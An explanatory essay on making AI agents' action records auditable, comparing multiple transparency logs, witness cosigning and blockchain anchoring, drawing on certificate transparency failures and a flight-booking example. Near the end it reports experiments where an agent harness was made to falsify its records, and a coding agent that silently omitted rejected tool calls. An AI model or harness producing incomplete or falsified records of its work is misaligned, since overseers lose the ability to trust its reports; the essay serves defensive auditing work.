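Suppose the user's side, the agency and the airline register their records in logs A, B and C. The user buys the ticket on Thursday. The airline has bribed someone at log C to drop the agency's instruction, which names the fare. The user's auditor runs the comparison on Friday, with D set to one hour and T to two minutes.

| Record | Short hash | Log A | Log B | Log C |
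|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request: "cheap flight" | 3f | 10:00:04 | 10:00:05 | 10:00:04 |
| Agency's instruction to the airline: "cheapest fare" | a1 | 10:00:21 | 10:00:22 | none |
| Payment | d9 | 10:00:47 | 10:00:48 | 10:00:49 |
| Airline's sale: business class | 7c | 10:00:52 | 10:00:53 | 10:04:07 |

All three logs pass the growth and single-history checks. Log C's operator discarded the instruction before it entered the tree, so the log has only ever added entries and has shown everyone the same ones. An auditor who read only log C would find a request for a cheap flight and a business-class sale, with no instruction in between, and would probably conclude that the agency never asked for a cheap fare.

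Comparing the logs produces two reports. Hash a1 is reported MISSING from log C because the record is about a day old and D is only an hour. Hash 7c gets a TIME report because log C registered the sale more than three minutes after the others did. That could be an ordinary network delay, and it doesn't affect this dispute. The instruction missing from log C is relevant to the dispute, and the auditor can read it in logs A and B.

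The auditor still can't tell from the mismatch who is at fault. At least three explanations fit:

- Log C's operator dropped the record.
- The record never reached log C, because the agency didn't send it or the network failed.
- The agency wrote the instruction after the user complained, and the operators of logs A and B backdated it. Log C's operator refused to take part.

In the last case log C is the only honest log, so the auditor can't rely on the majority. More evidence can distinguish the three cases. If the agency holds a receipt from log C for the instruction, the algorithm also reports BROKEN RECEIPT, and the agency can prove that log C's operator, or someone with its key, signed for a record that is no longer in the log. If somebody saved a tree head from log A on Thursday that covers the instruction, the agency can't have invented the record after Thursday. The agency's signature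 doesn't show when the record was made, since the agency could have signed the instruction at any time.

### Guarantees with m logs and r receipts

If the agency registers a record in all m logs and the auditor takes the union of all m logs, an attacker has to compromise every log to hide the record. If each of three logs had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three were compromised would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

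The guarantee is weaker if the agency uses only some of the logs or the auditor reads only some. Suppose the agency registers a record in s of the m logs and the auditor reads t of them. At least s + t − m logs are then in both groups. For the record to stay visible when f logs are dishonest, that number has to be greater than f:

```
s + t − m  >  f
```

If a record is registered in three of five logs and an auditor reads four, the auditor reads at least 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 logs where the record was registered, so one dishonest operator cannot hide it. If the auditor reads only three logs, the record may have been registered in just one of them, and that log's operator can hide it.

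To protect a record's date, the auditor requires r receipts from different logs and takes the r-th earliest time as the time by which the record existed. The agency needs r dishonest logs to backdate an "approval" of business class. With r = 2, a false receipt from log C alone has no effect, because the second-earliest receipt comes from an honest log and has the true date. As with a vote among verifiers, a stricter rule is easier to block. If the auditor requires receipts from all three logs, one slow or hostile log can make a genuine record look late or leave it without enough receipts.

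Demanding receipts also gives some protection against a split view. Suppose the agency again signs two versions of its instruction, one for each auditor, and only log C is dishonest. Each version needs two receipts, so the agency must also register each in log A or log B. Both auditors read both logs, so they both find two contradictory instructions signed by the agency. In general, the agency needs r dishonest logs to hide each version from the other auditor. This protection works only if the auditors reject any record with fewer than r receipts and read all the logs.

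None of this helps if all the log operators collude. Suppose the same people control logs A, B and C. After the complaint, the agency writes an approval in the user's name and dates it to Thursday morning. The operators rebuild their trees from that point with the approval in place and issue new receipts. All three logs now hold the same records with times a second apart, and every auditor sees the same history. The growth check fails only for someone who saved a tree head between the purchase and the rebuild. An auditor without such a tree head can follow the whole algorithm and will report no differences.

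### Why browsers ask for more than one log

Web certificates have been recorded in several logs for years. When a certification authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the certificate. An SCT is weaker than a receipt with an inclusion proof, because the log may sign it before adding the certificate. Browsers reject a certificate that doesn't come with enough SCTs.

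The main reason for requiring several signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) is to keep websites working when a log fails. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, wrote for the Chrome team that the policy asks for multiple SCTs so that misbehaviour in any one log is "non-catastrophic". Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors certificate logs, says in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that competent certificate authorities would include spare SCTs anyway, and that the rule exists because some would otherwise include only one.

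Chrome and Apple currently have almost the same rules. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs SCTs from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. In both cases, the SCTs must come from at least two operators. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* ensures this by capping the SCTs per operator at one for the shorter certificates and two for the longer ones. At least one of the logs must still be approved when the browser checks the certificate. The others need only have been approved when they signed.

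Apple's earlier rules required more SCTs for certificates that lasted longer, including five for those lasting more than three years, because a log is more likely to fail over a longer period. By the same reasoning, two logs may be too few for agent records that an auditor might need in five years.

Chrome has twice required one SCT from a particular kind of log, and later dropped both rules. There were few log operators at first, so Chrome required one SCT from a log that Google ran. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*, reports that this requirement ended in April 2022, after Chrome had started checking SCTs in another way. When logs with newer software appeared, Chrome required one SCT from a log of the older type. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that the team feared several of the new logs might fail at once. Chrome's current policy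 doesn't include this second rule.

The rules set how many promises a certificate needs, but somebody also has to check that the promised entries appear in the logs. Treitz and Künnemann found no browser that requests inclusion proofs directly from a log. Doing so would slow the browser down and reveal to the log's operator which sites the user visits. Chrome has a partial substitute called SCT auditing. It sends Google a random selection of the certificates and SCTs that opted-in users encounter, and Google looks for them in the logs.

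Treitz and Künnemann analysed the effect of this extra check using Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks or proves that there are none. If the logs and the monitor (the service that reads the logs for false certificates) are honest, Certificate Transparency always identifies the authority responsible for a false certificate. A dishonest log can sign the SCT but hide the certificate from the monitor, which then cannot identify anyone responsible. SCT auditing removes the need to trust the logs if a user reports the certificate and the monitor acts on the report.

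For an agent audit, this is a good reason to collect receipts as well as log entries. If all three logs had dropped the agency's instruction, comparing them would reveal no mismatch, but a single receipt in the agency's files would show that the log that signed it had dropped the instruction.

### How certificate logs have failed

In the best-known security incident, attackers broke into Log Server 2, a log run by the certification authority DigiCert, on the evening of 2 May 2020. They got in through flaws in Salt, the software that managed the log's servers. DigiCert discovered the break-in the next day and made the log read-only. In *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, Rowley (2020) wrote on DigiCert's behalf that the intruders were running other programs on the machines and didn't seem to know they could reach the signing key. But DigiCert had no proof that they hadn't copied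 the key, so it assumed they had.

Chrome retired the log on 19 May. No certificates stopped working, because each had at least one SCT from another approved log. Chrome kept counting the log's SCTs dated up to early on 4 May (UTC), about a day after the break-in, although a thief with the key could have put any date on an SCT. O'Brien explained that an earlier cut-off would have broken certificates without protecting anyone, since each certificate still needed an SCT from a trustworthy log. Removing the log entirely would have made millions of certificates fail.

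An auditor who counts receipts to establish a date needs a stricter rule. Rowley's own proposal, to distrust everything after the last tree head known to be good, suits an audit better. The log had signed that tree head about two hours before the break-in. A receipt from an exposed log should count only if a tree head from before the theft covers the record.

A single wrong bit ended another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022. At 01:02 Universal Time on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor rebuilt the root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries and got a result that didn't match the signed tree head. He traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. By flipping each bit of that entry's correct hash in turn, he found that the hash in the tree differed from it by one bit. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before the log signed the tree head.

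DigiCert couldn't repair its Yeti2022 log because it had already signed the wrong root. To make the entry fit, it would have needed to find data that produced the faulty hash, which nobody knows how to do. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, set the retirement for 21 July and stressed that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Website visitors did not notice any disruption.

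A Trust Asia log produced what looked like a split view. On 4 November 2020 it signed a tree head for 228,935 entries, and about two hours later it signed one for 455,962. Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported that no valid consistency proof could join the two. Another observer, Kurt Roeckx, had saved the log's earlier tree heads. They showed that the log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks before, and that it had signed a tree head for 454,600 entries within a second of the one for 228,935. Trust Asia found that engineers had copied the live system for a stress test and accidentally connected a test machine to the live one, so some new entries went into the test database. Chrome decided to retire the affected logs.

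Missing entries and wrong times can also be accidental. After a database migration in December 2021, Let's Encrypt's Oak 2022 log returned no data for some old entries. Porada (2021) says in *2021-12-08 Oak CT Log Database Migration Post-mortem* that rows were missing from the new database and that the team restored them from the original copy. The following March, Gable (2022) reported in *Oak 2022* that the same migration had left a few entries with times days or weeks later than those of neighbouring entries. An auditor comparing logs in those months would have seen what looked like a dropped record and a false date.

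Ayer counted 23 certificate log failures from 2016 to 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log could not recover. The first three columns of the table below come from his talk, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, and the last shows which part of the algorithm would have detected each kind of failure.

| Failure | Number | Fatal | Report from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log signed an SCT but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 | BROKEN RECEIPT or MISSING |
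| Log added certificates after its deadline | 5 | 0 | BROKEN RECEIPT or MISSING, until the log catches up |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 | None, because the auditor can't fetch a tree head |
| Inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 | REWRITTEN or SPLIT VIEW |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 | BAD ENTRIES |
| Entry that doesn't match the tree | 1 | 1 | BAD ENTRIES |
| Exposed key | 1 | 1 | None, unless someone misuses the key |

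Ayer attributes one failure to a security breach and none to a dishonest operator. The most common causes were accepting certificates faster than the log could add them and using an unsuitable database. DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log, for example, slowed down in March 2025 because its storage was configured for about half the load it needed to handle. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025) reports that accepted entries were still missing from the tree several days later. Ayer estimates that better software design would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

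If agent logs resemble certificate logs, a mismatch between them is therefore more likely to come from a fault than from fraud. The two may differ, because an airline has more to gain from one missing instruction than most people have from one missing certificate. A careful fraud might also be missing from Ayer's count. O'Brien says that Chrome can't distinguish accidents from intentional misbehaviour, so it responds to nearly every log incident as if it were intentional. An auditor can likewise stop relying on the log without accusing its operator of taking a bribe.

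### How complete are the services that read the logs?

The guarantee about the union depends on the auditor reading every entry, which few website owners do. Li and colleagues calculated that in 2018 even the smallest useful set of certificate logs grew by about 28 gigabytes a day. Most owners use a monitor, which downloads the logs and lets customers search for their own domain.

Li and colleagues tested five monitors in October 2018 by searching for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. They had no complete list for comparison, so they used the combined results of all five monitors. The best monitor missed 12.6% of these certificates and the worst missed 52.3%. For the least popular sites in the study, the monitors missed between 0.2% and 6.7%. The true figures may be higher, because the combined results may be incomplete. Adding the fifth monitor still raised the total for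 the popular sites from 376,308 to 382,051.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, repeated the searches every day for 52 days in early 2020, with six monitors and about 4,000 domains. They found that each monitor missed between 8.4% and 65.7% of 964,050 certificates. Those percentages include certificates that a monitor returned on some days but not on others, often because it was slow to process new ones. The share that a monitor never returned is much smaller in most cases:

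| Monitor | Missed at least once | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google Monitor | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate Spotter | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust Search | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook Monitor | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The figures are too old to rank today's services, but the causes could recur in any service that searches agent records. Entrust Search returned at most 5,000 results, which explains most of its missing certificates. Facebook Monitor lost certificates when it divided long results into pages. Entrust Search was also case-sensitive, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate by writing the domain as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". A dishonest agency could try the same trick with its agent's identifier.

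Entrust Search also read only the logs that Google ran. This was a reasonable shortcut while Chrome required an SCT from one of them, although it still missed 35 certificates that were in none of Google's logs. Chrome dropped that rule in 2022, so a certificate may now be in just two logs, both run by other operators, and a monitor that reads neither will miss it.

Detection also fails if nobody reads the result. When files went missing from one of Cloudflare's new logs in the summer of 2025, the company's monitor recorded the problem but didn't send an alert, according to Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*.

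For a single dispute, an auditor can avoid both the search service and the full download. It gets one tree head from before the purchase and one from after the complaint, downloads every entry in between, and combines those entries with a few hashes from the older tree to recompute the newer root. If the result matches the root in the newer tree head, the auditor has every entry the log added in that period. The auditor can't check a list of search results this way, because an inclusion proof shows only that a result is in the log, not that the list is complete.

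## One log with many witnesses, or an anchor in a public ledger

An auditor who compares several logs has to download the same records from each one. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Merkle Tree Certificates* that web certificates usually sit in more than one log, so monitors fetch most of them several times. Other designs keep each record in a single log and focus on the split view, in which the log's operator shows the user's auditor "cheapest fare" and the airline's auditor "business class". Outsiders can prevent or expose that deception without storing any records, because they only need to compare the log's tree heads. Each tree head is a few hundred bytes at most, regardless of how many entries the log holds.

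### Gossip between auditors

In gossip, the people who rely on a log send each other the tree heads they have received. In the flight dispute, the user's auditor holds root A for eight entries and the airline's auditor holds root B for eight entries, so they discover the split view as soon as they exchange tree heads.

The comparison takes more work if the log has grown. If the airline's auditor holds a tree head for 12 entries, its root would differ from root A even if the log were honest. The auditors ask the operator for a consistency proof from eight entries to 12. A dishonest operator can't produce one, but it can claim a technical fault. The auditors can then download the 12 entries and compute the root of the first eight themselves. If they get root B, the entries and the two signed tree heads prove the split view.

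Browsers never adopted gossip on a large scale, although designers of certificate logs had expected it to catch split views. A browser would have to fetch a tree head and an inclusion proof before it had anything to compare, which takes time and reduces privacy. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes two further obstacles. If the browser checks only after loading a page, a malicious page has time to disable the check. An attacker who controls the user's Internet connection can also block every message to an honest party, so the user who most needs gossip may be unable to take part.

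These obstacles matter less for auditors, who have more time and usually a reliable connection. Anyone can also join the gossip without permission, including a consumer group. But the auditors have to know about each other, and an airline's refund desk that has a valid proof for "business class" has no reason to look for the user's auditor.

### How witnesses cosign a tree head

Syta and colleagues propose making the comparison before anyone relies on the tree head. The log's operator sends each new tree head to a group of independent witnesses, who check it and add their own signatures (cosignatures). Auditors reject any tree head with too few cosignatures. They can check cosignatures offline, so blocking their connection doesn't help an attacker. An attacker who steals the log's key must still show the forged tree head to witnesses, any of whom may publish it.

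Their protocol, CoSi, combines thousands of cosignatures into one short signature. A round has four steps:

1. The operator announces the round. The witnesses pass messages along a branching tree, so nobody has to contact all the others.
2. Each witness picks a secret random number v and sends back a commitment, Gᵛ, where G is a public number. The commitments are multiplied together on their way to the operator.
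3. The operator hashes the combined commitment with the tree head. The result is the challenge, c.
4. Each witness checks the tree head and returns the response v − cx, where x is its secret key. Adding the responses gives r, and the final signature is the pair (c, r).

A toy example with two witnesses shows why one signature is enough. It sets G = 2, keeps only remainders after division by 23 (or by 11 for the responses), and assumes the hash gives c = 7.

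| | Witness 1 | Witness 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key x | 3 | 5 | Nobody computes this |
| Public key 2ˣ | 8 | 9 | 8 × 9 = 72, remainder 3 |
| Random number v | 4 | 9 | Nobody computes this |
| Commitment 2ᵛ | 16 | 6 | 16 × 6 = 96, remainder 4 |
| Response v − 7x | 5 | 7 | 5 + 7 = 12, remainder 1 |

The auditor receives the signature (7, 1) and knows the combined public key, 3. It computes 2¹ × 3⁷ = 4374, which leaves a remainder of 4, the combined commitment. It then checks that hashing 4 with the tree head gives 7. The secret keys cancel out, so the auditor needs only the combined values, however many witnesses took part. Each witness must prove beforehand that it knows its own secret key. Otherwise, a dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's key and sign for both.

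In tests, CoSi collected cosignatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds per round trip. Adding it to a certificate log's software took 315 lines of code. If a witness is offline, the signature records it as missing, and the auditor decides whether enough others signed. The signature is under 100 bytes when nearly everyone signs, but with 8,000 witnesses, the list of who signed can increase its size to about 1,060 bytes.

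### The witness protocol in use today

Current systems have only a handful of witnesses per log, so they can manage without combined signatures. In the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, one of the C2SP specifications that many newer logs share, each witness signs separately. It stores only the latest tree head it has cosigned for each log. The log's operator sends it a new tree head, the size of the previous one and a consistency proof between the two. The witness then

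1. checks that it knows the log and that the log's signature is valid;
2. checks that the stated previous size equals the size it last cosigned;
3. verifies the consistency proof or, if the size hasn't changed, checks that the root hasn't either;
4. saves the new tree head, and only then returns a cosignature with the current time.

Suppose a witness has cosigned root A, the root of the eight-entry log that contains "cheapest fare". The operator now wants the same witness to cosign the version that contains "business class".

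| The operator's attempt | Why the witness refuses |
|---|---|
| Submit root B as an extension of the six undisputed entries | The witness last cosigned eight entries, not six |
| Submit root B with eight as the previous size | The size is the same but the root is different |
| Extend the "business class" version to 12 entries and submit that | No consistency proof leads from root A to this version |

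Each attempt gives the witness a tree head, signed by the log, that conflicts with one it already has. The protocol allows the witness to keep a request whose consistency proof fails, as possible evidence of misconduct, but doesn't require it to. A witness for agent audits should have to keep and publish such requests, because only refusing them protects the auditors without exposing the operator.

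The protection depends on the witness keeping a record of the latest tree head it signed. If a witness handled two requests at once and saved their tree heads in the wrong order, it could replace a newer tree head with an older one and later sign a different continuation. The protocol therefore requires the witness to compare and save in a single uninterrupted step. Restoring a witness, or a log that runs on attested hardware, from an old backup would cause the same problem.

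### Who runs witnesses, and for which logs?

Sigsum is an open-source system that logs signed checksums, for example of software releases. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes Sigsum's first built-in production policy, which lists two logs and three witnesses. The witnesses belong to separate companies, but Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent. The encryption tool age uses this policy for its releases.

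The Witness Network serves a wider range of logs. It collects public witnesses and maintains open lists of logs, which the witnesses load automatically. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda used it for a service that looks up people's encryption keys. He added the log to a list, picked three of the witnesses that accepted it, and required cosignatures from two of them. This added less than a second to each update.

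Google's TrustFabric team also designed ArmoredWitness, a small device that volunteers around the world can plug in. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, 15 were in place when the undated post appeared. Together with the witnesses that Google, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* list, that gives the following minimum count:

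| Operator | Witnesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis | 3 in Sigsum's policy | Production |
| Google's TrustFabric team | 15 ArmoredWitness devices | In operation with volunteer custodians |
| Google's TrustFabric team | 2 others | Development and staging, with a production witness in preparation |
| IPng Networks | 2 | Testing and staging |
| Geomys | 1 | Staging |

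Six operators from only four separate groups of companies run these 23 witnesses. The 15 devices count as one party for most purposes, and Transparency.dev describes TrustFabric as the single reputation behind them. Other people also run test witnesses, so the total is higher.

Much of this network is still experimental. The keyserver's policy includes Google's development witness, which Google says nobody should rely on for any reason, and Geomys's staging witness, which Geomys warns is likely to encounter bugs. These may be acceptable for a demonstration, but a company that needs its receipts to hold up in court would want production witnesses under contract.

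The first widely shared witness software, OmniWitness, covered logs for Go software packages, Android system files, Linux firmware, Sigsum, and the software-signing service Sigstore. None of these logs holds records of what AI agents did. An August draft hosted by the IETF (2026) comes closer. Its log entries are typically hashes of signed records, and parties other than the log's operator check the tree heads. Sello, a proposed protocol in which services sign records about an agent's requests, also uses a witnessed log.

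### How many cosignatures are enough?

One dishonest witness can defeat Valsorda's policy, which requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses. The log operator shows root A to one honest witness and root B to the other, and the dishonest witness cosigns both, so each version has two valid cosignatures. Valsorda writes that clients are safe from a split view "unless a quorum of witnesses is colluding with the log", but this attack needs only one colluding witness.

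A simple count shows how many cosignatures would prevent this. Let n be the number of witnesses, k the number of cosignatures that every auditor demands, and f the number of dishonest witnesses. The operator needs k cosignatures on each version, or 2k in total, from only n witnesses. At least 2k − n witnesses must therefore have signed both. An honest witness never does that, so a split view is impossible if

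```
2k − n  >  f
```

With seven witnesses, the choices are:

| Cosignatures required (k) | Witnesses that must sign both versions (2k − 7) | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that can be offline (7 − k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Requiring signatures from four of the seven witnesses tolerates no dishonest witness, because two groups of four may have only one witness in common, and that witness may be dishonest. Requiring five tolerates two dishonest witnesses. Requiring all seven gives the best protection against a split view, but then a single broken witness server stops the log from issuing any tree head that an auditor will accept.

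Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. For the log to keep working when f of them do, k can be at most n − f. Substituting this into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, or n > 3f. The smallest group that withstands both kinds of attack by f witnesses therefore has 3f + 1 members and requires 2f + 1 cosignatures. For f = 2, the log needs cosignatures from five of seven witnesses. If two refuse to sign and a third loses power, the log has to wait until one of the three signs.

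Syta and colleagues give the same numbers in a footnote, but their main guarantee is weaker. An auditor who demands f + 1 cosignatures, which is three with seven witnesses and f = 2, knows that at least one honest witness has seen the tree head. Different honest witnesses may still have seen different versions, so somebody has to collect and compare what they publish to discover a split view. Preventing one takes five cosignatures.

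The cosignatures also help date a record, by the same rule as receipts from several logs. If at most two witnesses are dishonest, the record existed by the third-earliest cosignature time.

### When auditors trust different witnesses

The calculation assumes that all auditors use the same list. If the user's auditor requires k₁ cosignatures from one list and the airline's auditor k₂ from another, the number of witnesses that must sign both versions is at least k₁ + k₂ − u, where u is the number of different names on the two lists together. Two auditors who each require five out of seven get very different protection depending on how many names their lists share:

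| Names on both lists | Different names in total (u) | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Dishonest witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | A split view is possible even if all are honest |

In the last row, the operator shows one version of the log to the three witnesses that only the user's auditor trusts and to two of the shared witnesses. It shows the other version to the remaining five. Every witness sees a log that only grows, and each auditor gets five valid cosignatures.

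Auditors' witness lists may diverge without anyone intending it. Sigsum never changes a named policy after releasing it, so that a proof that passes today will still pass in five years. When better witnesses become available, the project will publish a new policy under a new name. An auditor using the 2025 policy may then share few witnesses with one using a later policy. The parties to an agent audit should agree on the list before the purchase and save it with the records.

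Monitors, who read the log for suspicious entries, can compensate for a low threshold by demanding more cosignatures. In Valsorda's example, clients accept three cosignatures out of ten, and monitors then need at least eight. The formula gives 3 + 8 − 10 = 1, so this works only if all ten witnesses are honest. With nine cosignatures, monitors could tolerate one dishonest witness. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* doesn't yet define how monitors would get the extra cosignatures, and marks that part as still under discussion.

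The operator can also try to show someone an old tree head without creating a second version. The airline's auditor might receive the tree head for six entries, which has genuine cosignatures but predates the agency's instruction. The auditor can catch this by checking the times on the cosignatures. An honest witness that has moved on to eight entries won't cosign the old tree head again, so the operator can't give it a newer date. Valsorda's first version of the keyserver lacked this check on the monitoring side, and adding it took about 15 lines of code.

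### Cosigners in Merkle Tree Certificates

The largest planned use of cosigning is for web certificates. In the design Benjamin and colleagues describe, each certification authority runs its own log. The authority adds a certificate's details to the log, then signs the log's tree and asks outside cosigners to sign it too. The website presents an inclusion proof and the cosignatures instead of the usual signature and the promises from several logs.

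One reason for the change is that signatures that resist quantum computers are large. The smaller of the two versions that Benjamin and colleagues discuss is 2,420 bytes per signature. A certificate today needs at least three signatures, one from the authority and two from logs, which would total 7,260 bytes at that size. In the new design, browsers that already hold recent hashes from the log don't need any of these signatures. Five cosignatures of this size would add about 12 kilobytes to an agent's receipt, although all the records under one tree head could share a single copy.

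Benjamin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of outside cosigner. A witness checks consistency proofs and stores almost nothing. A mirror also keeps a copy of the log's entries and serves it to the public. The difference matters if the log's operator builds one consistent tree but withholds some entries. Witnesses would cosign that tree, because the proofs contain only hashes, and an auditor would know that entry 7 exists without being able to read it. The auditor could get the entry from a mirror instead. But if the entry is only a hash of the conversation with the booking agent, the mirror can't supply the conversation.

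When these certificates carry signatures, Chrome requires at least two cosignatures, one from the certification authority and one from a mirror that Chrome recognises. This guarantees that a copy of the log exists outside the authority, but it doesn't guarantee a single history, because two certificates may rely on different mirrors. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise monitors to compare the tree heads of every cosigner that browsers trust. Even then, a mirror colluding with the authority could cosign a secret version of the log for a victim and show monitors the public one. An agent audit that has to withstand a corrupt mirror needs a larger quorum of cosigners.

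The system isn't yet in general use. Google (2026) plans to invite established operators of certificate logs to help start it in the first quarter of 2027. It also plans to set the requirements for other certification authorities before a wider phase in the third quarter.

### Anchoring records in a public ledger

Witnesses work only if the auditors agree on which witnesses to trust. Anchoring is meant to avoid the need for that agreement by writing the tree head, or another hash that covers the records, to a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under shared rules, so everyone who reads it should find the same entries in the same order. If the user's auditor and the airline's auditor both compare their records with the hash on the ledger, conflicting versions of the agency's instruction can't both match.

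Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built such a system for AI agents. It records each action in eight fields. Four cover what the model proposed, which rules it was checked against, what ran, and what changed. The other four cover human approval, the information the agent used, the software it used, and which agent delegated the task. The booking agency's instruction to the airline would go in the delegation field, with a pointer to the event that prompted it.

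The recorder links the events in a hash chain, as Emirdag's draft does. It then groups them into batches, 100 at a time in the main test, and computes a hash tree for each batch. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the anchored value is

```
Rₜ = hash(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)
```

Each value depends on the previous one, so removing a whole batch breaks the chain. For each batch, the ledger stores only the 32-byte value, a pointer to the previous value, the batch number, the submitting account and the time. The operator keeps the events and encrypts each one under a separate key. For an investigation of the flight, the operator could give an auditor the keys for three events without revealing the rest of the batch.

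Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system mostly on simulated agent activity. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, versus 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. They describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but the increase over plain logging is about 27 microseconds. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder prepares and signs an anchor at the end of each batch. A replay of 38 events from five real coding-agent runs showed the same pattern with shorter times.

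They also tried to tamper with the records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With hash trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an event | Detected in 9 of 10 positions | All detected | All detected |
| Reorder events | All detected | All detected | All detected |
| Show a second version of the history | None detected | None detected | All detected |

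The hash chain missed only the edit to the last event, which has no later event to check it against. The bottom row confirms that an auditor needs an outside reference to choose between two internally valid histories. But in that test the verifier already had the original version's anchored values, so the experiment didn't show that two real auditors would find the right anchor.

Finding the anchor takes some prior agreement. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that anchoring is the only method they compared that needs no agreement on a trusted intermediary, but they didn't compare witnessed logs. The auditor still has to know which ledger program and account belong to the agency. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the agency publish this in a signed statement. A dishonest agency could open two accounts, anchor a different record under each, and tell the user about one and the airline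 about the other. The parties therefore have to agree on the account before the purchase, just as they would have to agree on a list of witnesses.

### The delay between anchors

Until the recorder writes an anchor, an attacker who controls the agency's machine can change the events in the current batch. Shorter batches reduce this period but need more anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work needed to write 100 anchors on a test network, then estimated the cost for 100,000 events at assumed prices. They compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a "layer 2", a cheaper network that processes transactions itself and settles them on Ethereum.

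| Events per anchor | Time between anchors, at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Only a busy agent records one event per second. A booking agent that records 20 events a day would take five days to fill a batch of 100, and in that time the agency could rewrite "business class" after a complaint. Anchoring at fixed times as well would be safer. At the prices in the table, an anchor every minute on a layer 2 would cost about $3.30 a day.

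An operator can also deliberately delay an anchor or blame a delay on an outage. Many layer 2 networks rely on a single server to order transactions, and if that server fails or refuses the anchor, the operator may have to submit it through Ethereum. Even with a public ledger, an outside observer still has to check whether anchors arrive on schedule.

An anchor shows only that a record existed by the time it was anchored. If the agency writes an approval on Friday and dates it Thursday, Friday's anchor can't support the earlier date. The anchor also doesn't show who wrote the record or whether the user approved the fare. Like a log that holds only hashes, it can't replace a record that the agency has lost.

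### Records that never reach the log

A witness that cosigns a tree head has "verified the consistency" of it, according to *tlog cosignature*, but doesn't vouch for the log's contents. In Transparency.dev's example of a firmware log, a witness can't tell whether the logged firmware is legitimate. If the agency registers a false instruction, seven honest witnesses will cosign the tree that contains it. They would probably also have cosigned DigiCert's damaged Yeti 2022 tree, because an entry that doesn't match its own hash need not break a consistency proof.

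Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could do more before signing, such as rejecting a wrong timestamp, applying known rules to a certificate or even rebuilding a program from its source code. For agent records, a witness might check that an approval comes before the purchase. It would then have to read the records, which takes more work and reveals information about the customers, and it still couldn't know what the user had said to the agent.

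A missing record is even harder to detect, because a witness has nothing to examine. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals and say that nobody can detect an event missing from within a batch from the log alone. They suggest, but haven't built, a system that runs the software handling the agent's calls on attested hardware, so that an auditor could check that the agency hadn't switched off the recording.

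Witnesses therefore can't fully replace a second log. In the earlier example with three logs, log C lacked the agency's instruction. Witnesses would still have cosigned every tree head from that log, and an anchor would have preserved the same incomplete history. Registering important records in two logs, each with its own witnesses, would protect against split views and an omission by one operator. If the agency never submits the instruction to any log, the auditor has to get it from the airline that received it.

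## Records signed by the services the agent dealt with

The airline received the agency's instruction, so it can record what arrived even if the agency records nothing. Some researchers want audits to start from records like this, with the other party to each transaction signing what it saw. They argue that the weakest point is when somebody writes the record, before any verifier or log is involved, because extra logs only store more copies of a false record.

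Tests on existing agents support the concern. An agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, also writes the record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. They then made one harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because a hash chain only shows that nobody changed the record after it was written.

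Records can also lose content without an attack. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted tool calls from its records of 19 of 28 runs in one set. It had rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

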